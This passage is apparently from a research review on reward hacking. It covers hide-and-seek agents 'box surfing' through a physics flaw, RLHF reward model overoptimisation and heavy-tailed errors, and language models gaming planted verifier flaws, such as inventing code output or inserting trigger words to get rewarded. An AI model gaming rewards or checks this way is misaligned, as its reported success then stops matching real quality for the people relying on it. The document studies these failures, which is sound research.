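Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step after a preparation phase, the hiders get +1 if all of them are hidden and −1 otherwise, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents can move boxes and ramps and lock them in place. The teams went through a definite sequence of strategies:

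| Strategy | Approximate number of episodes |
|---|---|
| Hiders build forts from boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers climb over the walls with ramps | 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area | 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" on boxes to the forts | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes as well | Later |

Surfing depends on a flaw in the simulator, which lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they aren't touching the ground. A seeker that climbs a locked ramp and steps onto a box can therefore grab the box and ride it to the fort. The reward contains no obvious mistake, since the seekers do see the hiders. It counts as wrong only if the designers wanted seekers to win by physically possible means.

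An episode lasts 240 steps, so surfing took about 91 billion steps to appear, roughly 90,000 times as many as in the gridworld experiments. Baker and colleagues don't report how often random play would produce it, but it requires several manoeuvres in the right order. The discovery view would predict such a long wait for an exploit like this.

But the search accounts for only part of the wait. Until the hiders began to lock the ramps away, at about 110 million episodes, a seeker could carry a ramp to the fort, so surfing offered little extra reward. The flaw was there from the first episode, but a designer who calculated the value of surfing at the start of training would have found that it was almost zero. The remaining 270 million episodes of the wait are a better estimate of how long the search took. Seekers also had to know how to use ramps before they could surf, and they learned this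 from a strategy that was already rewarded.

The table below sets the cases side by side.

| Exploit | Correct steps before it pays | Proxy reward compared with the intended behaviour | Training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race grid | 2 from an arrow cell | Equal | Under 1 million steps |
| Tomato bucket | A short walk | Higher | Under 1 million steps |
| CoastRunners loop | Not reported | 20% above the human average | Not reported |
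| Atari loops | Not reported | Lower in game score, unclear after clipping | Early in 200 million frames |
| Frozen reward models | Not reported | Not reported | Under 50 million steps |
| Box surfing | Several manoeuvres | Higher once the ramps are locked away | 380 million episodes |

The exploit that needed a lot of coordination appeared later than those that needed little, but the cases also differed in algorithm, task and amount of computation. None of the sources measured how often random play would produce the exploit.

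### What the catalogues leave out

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, present 26 such cases, 16 of them newly documented, from the work of over 100 researchers. They checked the accounts for accuracy, which is valuable because such stories often change in the retelling. The anecdotes can't establish their conclusion that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, because nobody knows how many training runs produced no surprises.

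Such a catalogue includes only exploits that happened, that someone noticed, and that were surprising enough to write down. A boat going in circles on video is much easier to spot than a policy that gives slightly too little insulin. The catalogue also omits reward errors that no learner exploited, however large they were.

An invented example shows why this matters for prediction. Suppose a catalogue lists 20 exploited errors, 16 with short exploits and 4 with long ones, and omits 80 errors that no learner exploited. The catalogue seems to show that short exploits are more dangerous, but it would look the same in both of the following worlds.

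| | Short exploits | Long exploits |
|---|---|---|
| In the catalogue | 16 | 4 |
| Never exploited, world A | 64 | 16 |
| Never exploited, world B | 4 | 76 |
| Share exploited, world A | 20% | 20% |
| Share exploited, world B | 80% | 5% |

Length predicts exploitation very well in world B but not at all in world A. The same problem affects magnitude, reachability and discovery probability, and adding more cases to the catalogue would not solve it.

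A representative sample of 20 unexploited errors would be enough to tell world A from world B, since about 16 would have short exploits in world A and about one in world B. Such a sample is hard to get because people rarely look for errors that have caused no trouble. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves.

### Misses that experimenters did record

A few of the studies above report exploits that a learner missed. In another task by Leike and colleagues, the direct route to the goal passes a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by pressing a button, although the designers want it to leave the button alone. A frozen agent ends with a return of about −100, while one that reaches the goal gets 50 points minus a penalty for its steps, so making the detour to press the button gives a much higher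 return on average. A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not.

Rainbow almost certainly pressed the button many times while it was moving at random, so a failure to discover the button doesn't explain the difference between the two algorithms. When the environment freezes the agent, it replaces the agent's chosen move with a different one, and Rainbow assigns the bad result to the replacement. Its estimate of the chosen move's value stays high, so it never learns that the direct route is risky. The error was the same size and equally reachable for both algorithms. The difference came from how each one learned from its experience, which none of the four properties describes.

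Baker and colleagues trained agents in seven versions of hide-and-seek with the same physics, and in four of them the agents never surfed. In the three versions with walls, the agents went through all six stages, including surfing. Without walls, one version stopped after four stages and three stopped after two. In two of those three, the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields, so there were no forts for seekers to surf into. The learner's settings also mattered, as runs with a quarter of the default batch size or less never converged.

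Baker and colleagues came closer to varying one property at a time in a variant where seekers collect food and hiders protect it. The hiders pushed the seekers into a corner before the seekers could move and walled them in with boxes, rather than building a large fort around the food as the researchers had expected. This strategy emerged after about 35 billion steps with no penalty for hiders who went near the walls, 70 billion when the penalty applied after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. The penalty delayed the strategy but did not prevent it. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reports that in rare cases hiders in the same project took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for leaving the play area.

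Among control tasks, the nine faulty rewards of Pan and colleagues come closest to a proper test, since four of them did no harm as the networks grew. But those rewards differ in many ways at once, and nine cases are too few to separate the effects. A gridworld experiment could separate them much better. Testing four sizes of error at four distances from the start, with 20 random seeds each, would take 320 runs. At a million steps per run, that is fewer total steps than Ibarz and colleagues used to train seven Atari agents. The experimenters would have to report every run. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst-performing quarter of theirs to reduce the variance, and if "worst" means lowest reward, the dropped runs are the most likely to have missed an exploit.

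## Error size in reward models learned from human preferences

Someone who writes a gridworld's reward by hand can usually work out where it is wrong. This is much harder when the reward is a neural network fitted to people's choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

For each prompt, a person sees two answers and picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single number, gives each answer a score *r*. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y*′ with probability

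1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)]/*s*)),

where *s* is larger when people's choices are noisier. With *s* = 1, a gap of 1 point means that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices as well as possible.

A reward model is fitted only to answers that people compared, so nothing corrects its scores for very different answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the data, the reward model may keep raising the score long after extra length has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that a reward model gave high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

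Even for answers in the data, comparisons give little information about the size of a large score gap. By the formula above, people choose the lower-scoring answer about once in 150 comparisons when the gap is 5 points and once in 22,000 when it is 10. A hundred comparisons can't distinguish the two, so a reward model can overrate an excellent answer by 5 points and still fit the data almost perfectly.

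### What the KL penalty puts out of reach

Developers therefore try to keep the policy close to its initial policy, whose answers usually resemble the data. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where π₀ is the initial policy and the sum runs over all answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The learner then maximises its average proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence. Making a one-in-a-million answer appear 1% of the time costs about 0.08 nats, and giving it every time costs 13.8.

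The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's initial probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an exploit has initial probability *q*, and its proxy reward exceeds that of every other answer by *g*. It makes up more than half of the optimal policy's answers when

*g* > λ log[(1 − *q*)/*q*].

With λ = 0.1, an exploit with an initial probability of one in a million needs an advantage of 1.4 points, and an exploit at one in a trillion needs 2.8. Making the exploit a million times rarer only doubles the error it needs, but multiplies the take-off time under plain policy gradient by a million. The penalty reduces how often the optimal policy uses an exploit, but a large enough error can outweigh the penalty even when the exploit is extremely rare at the start.

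### Gold rewards and the curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true reward changes as a policy is optimized more strongly against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the true, or gold, reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

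They optimised against each proxy with PPO, a policy gradient algorithm for reinforcement learning, and separately with best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-*n* involves no training, and its KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 nats for *n* = 1,000.

In both cases gold reward first rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

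*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to *n* = 1,000 and then found that it held up to *n* = 60,000. The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the errors outweigh the improvement.

For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all sizes of reward model, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. Gold reward peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), so small changes in β matter a great deal. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, the peak is a gain of 1.8 at about 20 nats. Reducing β to 0.3 moves the peak to a gain of 3.1 at about 106 nats. (These values of α and β are invented.)

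Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that number, more data helped. Four times as much data improved the gold reward considerably, but training on the same data four times did not.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-*n* did for a similar gain, so a KL limit that is safe for one method may not suit the other.

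### Later tests of the curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Smaller policies, and those allowed less KL divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) confirmed the benefit of larger reward models on a small scale, comparing a model with 160 million parameters to one with 70 million.

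Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one for a simplified model in which gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy can move at most *K* nats and the data contain *M* comparisons, then

gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the probability that a possible answer is relevant to a given prompt. With *p* = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is about 6.4, so moving further than 6.4 nats can't raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to only 8.7 nats. In their experiments, which used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, the predicted dependence on the amount of data fitted well. The result bounds how much true reward the data can support, but it doesn't predict how far true reward falls if the policy moves beyond that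 point.

### A larger policy is not always a worse one

Gao and colleagues also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. The KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both policies.

This counts against a simple version of the capability view, on which a larger learner should exploit the same faulty reward more. The result may differ from Pan and colleagues' because both language models could already write nearly any kind of answer before reinforcement learning, so the larger one gained few new exploits. But two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold. Gao and colleagues also note that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for a policy that is.

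Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested four policy sizes on creative writing. Their reward models were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. One type answered immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. A separate model with 32 billion parameters, trained on readers' votes on Reddit, provided the gold ratings.

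Gold ratings started to decline sooner for larger policies when the judge was a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters. The policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the roughly 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. The largest policy still reached the highest peak. With a judge of the same size that answered immediately, larger policies received higher gold ratings.

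These results don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL. A larger policy may follow the same curve but reach each KL in fewer steps, though Gao and colleagues' larger policy had a lower KL than the smaller one after the same number of steps. The comparison between judges is more informative, because the same increase in policy size brought an earlier decline with one judge but not with the other. The effect of capability therefore depended on the reward model.

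### When errors have a heavy tail

These curves don't explain why optimisation sometimes selects for error more than quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this by writing the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is the error. The outcome depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds *t* eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−*at*) for every positive *a*, as with a power law such as 1/*t*³. Otherwise it is light-tailed, as with a normal distribution.

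The proof considers a policy that occasionally gives answers with enormous errors. This policy raises the combined probability of all answers whose error exceeds *t* to 1/*t*, which adds about one point or more to the average proxy reward. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in nats, for three error distributions, calculated from the proof's construction.

| Error threshold *t* | New probability of exceeding it | Power law, 1/*t*³ | Exponential, exp(−*t*) | Normal |
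|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

If the error follows a power law, a policy can raise the average error by one point, ten points or a million while keeping its KL divergence from the initial policy as close to zero as one likes. Kwa and colleagues proved that, for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. If true reward is light-tailed, such a policy barely increases it, because the policy hardly differs from the initial one. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If the error is instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that raises the average error by *m* points must have a KL divergence of at least *m*²/2 nats.

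Kwa and colleagues also considered an optimiser that keeps only answers above a given proxy score. The next table shows the average true reward of those answers, again calculated separately. True reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it.

| Answers kept | Normal error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Best tenth | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Best thousandth | 2.4 | 0.3 |
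| Best millionth | 3.5 | 0.03 |

The power-law error has a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 1 for the normal error. A designer who tested both reward models on ordinary answers would therefore prefer the one with the power-law error, and mild selection would seem to confirm that choice. With that model, however, stronger selection removes nearly all of the gain, because extremely high scores almost always come from the error.

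Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. The proxy still overstates the gain.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Starling's scores for the chatbot's text and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but Kwa and colleagues considered them consistent with a light tail.

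Random sampling seldom reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The best one they found was so improbable under the chatbot that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot. This would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. Choosing the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers would give the same KL divergence.

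Newer measurements mostly agree. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that the top 20% of a newer reward model's scores closely followed a normal curve in nine further examples.

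But these are measurements of the reward, and its tail can look harmless even if the answers in it are bad. The estimates are also imprecise, as *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) argues. By the standard formula it quotes, an estimate from the top 1% of 16,000 scores can't reliably distinguish a light tail from a power law of 1/*t*⁷. Pooling prompts may also hide differences between them. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the tail separately for each prompt and adapts how it selects an answer.

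### Average error or upper tail

For learned reward models, the error's upper tail seems to predict exploitation better than its average. In a nearly direct test of this, Zhang and colleagues raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, keeping the sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on the results. With a power of 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, but no pair of answers changes order, so the reward model's ranking accuracy stays the same.

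Under a KL penalty, the heavier tails made the relation between proxy and gold reward unstable, so that more proxy reward did not consistently mean more gold reward. A Rényi penalty, which charges more when an answer becomes many times more likely, kept the two rewards more closely aligned. Raising an answer from one in a million to 1% costs 0.08 nats of KL but 4.6 nats of Rényi divergence of order 2. (That version is closely related to the χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues used.)

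Raychev and colleagues' results also count against relying on average accuracy. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, yet policies trained with the immediate-answer judges reached higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight comparisons. A reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. But the gold model was an immediate-answer judge, which may have favoured judges of the same type. In one setting, 94% of the best-rated policy's stories began with the same line, and a different judge preferred the immediate-answer policies' stories in only 42 of 80 comparisons. The gold ratings may therefore have missed some exploitation.

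Gao and colleagues offer weak evidence for the opposite view. Reward models with the same average loss on held-out comparisons led to similar gold rewards under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether that loss came from model size or from more data. This may be because the models came from the same family and learned from the same kind of data, so their average and tail errors shrank together. If so, the average would be a useful guide within one family but a poor one for comparing different kinds of reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points to another property, the spread of a reward model's scores. A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy in the same time if it scores the policy's answers too similarly, because the learner then improves slowly.

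The main weakness of the tail theory is its assumption that error and true reward are independent. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. Their theorem predicts that true reward keeps rising when errors are light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that answers with large errors also tend to be bad, though they can't rule out that the reward models in that experiment had heavy-tailed errors. In a simple example they give, the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors are light-tailed.

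Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, found a similar pattern in real reward models. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

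*n* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones, the final choice starts to get worse after *n* = 7 sampled answers when the means are 1 point apart, and after about 3,000 when they are 2 points apart. This happens even though neither tail is heavy. A designer therefore needs to know which answers have the highest scores as well as how quickly high scores become rare.

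The theory also assumes that the optimiser can find answers in the tail. Kwa and colleagues prove that ruinous policies with a small KL divergence exist, but say that whether training ends in one depends on the training dynamics. In the power-law example, only one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. A learner that samples 256 answers per step would need about 4 million steps, on average, to encounter one if its policy did not change. Best-of-*n* selects the highest-scoring answer regardless of how large its error is, so changes that preserve the ranking, like those of Zhang and colleagues, do not affect it. Developers can also cap the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart but does not change the order of answers below the cap, so any wrong answers there that score above right ones still do.

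## Whether the rate of errors or their pattern matters in automatically checked tasks

Some tasks need no learned reward model because a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with an answer key or running code against unit tests. Developers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they call the program the verifier. The reward is usually 1 or 0, so the verifier can err only by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative).

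An exploit can then never earn more reward than a correct answer. It can still earn more on average than an honest attempt, because honest attempts are sometimes wrong. Since the size of the reward errors hardly varies, RLVR is a good setting for testing whether the verifier's error rate matters more than which answers it misjudges.

### What the rates predict

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how random errors affect training with GRPO. Let TPR (the true-positive rate) be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and FPR (the false-positive rate) the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns TPR on average and a wrong one FPR. The difference, *J* = TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's index. In the simplest case, the model's share of wrong answers, *p*, changes at the rate

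d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Apart from a constant, this is the earlier two-output equation for policy gradient, with *J*/σ as the reward advantage of right answers. Wrong answers die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative. If *J* is zero, the model learns nothing.

Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors change the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome. They estimate that a verifier with *J* = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. That estimate is right when about half of the answers are wrong, but the equation implies longer delays as wrong answers become rarer. With 25% false positives and 25% false negatives (*J* = 0.5), cutting the share of wrong answers from 50% to 10% takes about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and cutting it to 1% takes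 about five times as long. These figures come from solving the equation and are not in the paper. In a training run of fixed length, such a delay lowers final accuracy.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, but the score also depended on the type of error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the score at *J* = 0.3 was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect verifier.

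### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for tolerance of reward errors in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards for a random share of questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics test MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. With 50% reversed, it failed to learn. Both results fit the theory, since reversing 40% of verdicts gives *J* = 0.2 and reversing 50% gives zero.

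Errors did more harm in other experiments. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that flipping the rewards of 10% of whole groups of answers made little difference on coding tasks, but that performance dropped substantially at 40% and above. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The difference is likely because GRPO compares answers only within their group, so a group whose answers are all right or all wrong normally has no effect on the model. That remains true if all the group's rewards are flipped, but flipping only some of them creates differences unrelated to the quality of the answers.

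Tolerance also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although *J* was still 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that models withstand misleading rewards on tasks they are already good at, but not on others. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes some of the apparent robustness to test questions in the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had improved on MATH-500 with random rewards, but on newly generated arithmetic problems, random or wrong rewards produced only small, unstable gains. The 40% figure comes from a related model on MATH-500, so it may overstate what a model can learn from such rewards.

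*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats the errors as random, with separate rates for false positives and false negatives, and uses those rates to correct the rewards or the gradient. These corrections improved training with both artificial and real verifier errors. All of this work describes a verifier by its error rates, which makes sense only if those rates stay roughly constant as the model changes.

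### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random from systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question and on features of the output, such as a particular word, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

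Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, but also accepts one stock phrase that makes up one in a thousand of the model's wrong answers. Its FPR is 0.1% and *J* is 0.999, which looks nearly perfect. If the model learns to give only that phrase, the FPR rises to 100% and *J* falls to zero, even though the verifier is the same.

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a perfect verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps with 256 answers per step, using a variant of GRPO. Both models started with about 20% of answers right, and the perfect verifier brought them to around 90%. They distinguished four outcomes:

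- Ideal training, where the verifier makes practically no errors.
- Delay, where true reward lags behind the ideal curve but ends up close to it.
- Plateau, where true reward rises but settles well below the ideal level.
- Collapse, where true reward eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

The table gives each trained model's accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
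|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
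| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo3-7B reached 80.0% and was still more than 13 points behind when training ended, so "delay" is a generous description of its result. But systematic false positives did far more harm than random ones, even though randomly accepting half of all wrong answers gives a high error rate from the start. The outcomes were the same across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 also showed delay, plateau and collapse for the same types of error.

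The "python" result is a problem for the theory based on *J*. This verifier never rejects a right answer, so its TPR is 1 and *J* can't be negative. The equation then implies that training can stall but can't make the model worse. It fails here because it assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong answers equally often, but this verifier always accepts some and never accepts the rest.

### Why "Certainly" stalled training and "python" ruined it

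The verifier rewarded a word in both cases, but training reinforced the behaviour that came with the word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote code and made up its output, since they couldn't run it.

Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

*C*(*t*) = average of *A**(*y*) over all outputs *y* that contain *t*.

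*A**(*y*) is the normalised advantage GRPO would give the output if the verifier were perfect. A positive *C*(*t*) means outputs with the trigger are right more often than the model's other outputs, and a negative one means they are right less often.

To test the measure, they sampled 10,240 outputs from OLMo3-7B before training and collected three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of the outputs. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, using a verifier that accepted any output containing that phrase.

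| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model repeated the instructions over and over instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear during training and did no harm.

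These numbers correspond to small differences in accuracy. OLMo3-7B got about 16% of its answers right before training. If all questions were equally hard, conditional advantages of 0.21 and −0.13 would correspond to outputs with the phrase being right about 24% and 11% of the time, respectively.

A rare phrase can disappear even when the verifier always rewards it. As in the softmax account, more common right answers that receive the same reward can displace it.

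This is good evidence that both the initial policy and the behaviour attached to the error matter. But it covers only a threefold range of frequencies, with a single run for each phrase, so it can't show how exploits that start at one in a million behave. In an extreme case from another run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that planted error had no effect on it.

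The same model did worse than the others with some milder errors. When the verifier accepted nearly right answers, the model's accuracy collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them provided little incentive to improve. Therefore, no fixed ranking of verifier errors can hold for every model.

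### A lower error rate with a worse result

Egashira and colleagues also modified the verifier that accepts nearly right answers so that it accepted wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. The modified verifier made only some of the original's errors, so its initial false positive rate was lower. Training still went worse than with the original, symmetric verifier, especially for OLMo3-7B, which collapsed instead of plateauing.

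The likely explanation is where the right answer lies within the accepted range. Suppose a model's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 3%. If the verifier accepts anything within 10% on either side, aiming at the right answer is the best policy and almost always succeeds. If it accepts only answers up to 10% too high, aiming at the right answer succeeds about half of the time, while aiming 5% too high succeeds about 90% of the time. The one-sided error gives the model a reason to be wrong. (The numbers are invented.)

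A high rate of false negatives can make a verifier look more harmful than it is. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers and *J* was close to zero. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo3-7B inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Learning was only delayed in both models, although the initial error rate was far higher than with "python".

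Errors can also interact. When the verifier rejected answers in English and also accepted wrong answers containing "Certainly", Qwen3-1.7B was only delayed, because a model that writes in Chinese seldom uses that word. OLMo3-7B collapsed completely, though neither error alone had caused this. Testing a verifier's errors one at a time may therefore miss the worst outcome.

### When the exploit pays only some of the time

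Egashira and colleagues also varied how reliably the verifier rewarded a trigger. With "python", they found three different outcomes:

| Share of wrong "python" outputs accepted | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 100% | Collapse |
| 80% | Long delay |
| 50% | Close to the ideal curve |

The average reward helps explain this. At 100%, a "python" output earns as much as a right answer, so a model that has settled on it cannot increase its reward by changing. At 80%, it earns 0.8 or slightly more on average, and a model that still produces some right answers can learn that they earn more reward. Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse at 80%, but it started to recover after about step 100.

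When the verifier rewarded the error 50% of the time, neither model exploited it. While about 20% of answers are right, the exploit's average reward of 0.5 exceeds the overall average by only about 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a right answer. Once more than half of the answers are right, the exploit earns less than average. Conditional advantage depends on the true reward, not on how often the verifier rewards the error, so it can't explain the harmless result, although Gupta and Joshi attribute that result to a conditional advantage that was too low.

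The error rate does matter, but the useful rate is how often a specific behaviour is wrongly rewarded, which an average over all wrong answers hides. Rewarding a "python" output every time is ruinous even if the model seldom produces it at first, whereas rewarding it half of the time is nearly harmless.

Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten meant that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfies both the faulty and the perfect verifier.

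### Test suites with natural gaps

Planted errors are easy to control but may not resemble those of real verifiers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied natural errors in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks. Each task has about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred tests per task.

Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with either the original tests or only the extra tests as the reward. Everything else was the same, and each version had five runs with different seeds. Zhang then scored all models with extra tests on 292 other tasks.

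The main hypothesis was that training on the leaky tests would lower accuracy on the new tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points. The measured drop was 0.20 points, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75, which supported the hypothesis. The leaky tests did inflate the training reward by 8.37 points.

In a second preregistered analysis, Zhang tested whether a check that takes little compute could locate the false positives. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that were false positives during training. On tasks that the check flagged as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

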